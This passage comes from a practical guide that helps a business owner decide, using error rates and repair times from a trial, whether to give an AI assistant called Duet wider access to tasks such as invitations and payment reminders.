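Four errors in 40 tasks is a rate of 10%, but with so few tasks the long-run rate could plausibly be as high as 23%. At these repair times, the owner would start to lose time at an error rate of about 26%, so Duet probably does save time here. One week of data would not have been enough to support this conclusion, because with 2 errors in 20 tasks the long-run rate could be as high as 30%, which is past the break-even point.

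The ten payment reminders are much weaker evidence. One error in ten is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, and one more 45-minute repair would have turned the small gain into a loss. The owner could extend the reminder trial by a month before deciding.

Wider access is reasonable for a kind of task if it saved time in both weeks, no serious error got past the review, and the allowance lasted. A serious error is a wrong recipient, a wrong amount, or a private detail sent to someone who shouldn't have it. One such error is enough to keep the approvals in place, however much time Duet saved. In this example, the owner might let Duet send invitations for internal meetings without approval but keep approving the ones to customers.

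It is best to widen access one step at a time, as with connecting apps. The log should also stay open for a few weeks after the trial, because some errors go unnoticed at first. For example, a customer who got a reminder for a bill she had already paid may not mention it until the next invoice arrives.

If the trial shows no saving, the owner can usually find what to try next in the notes. When reviews take a long time, Duet's answers may be leaving out sources the owner needs, and asking for invoice numbers or links could halve the time. If Duet keeps making the same kind of error, it may need a written rule. If the owner still loses time after a second fortnight with those changes, they can disconnect the apps and look again when Anthropic releases a new version.
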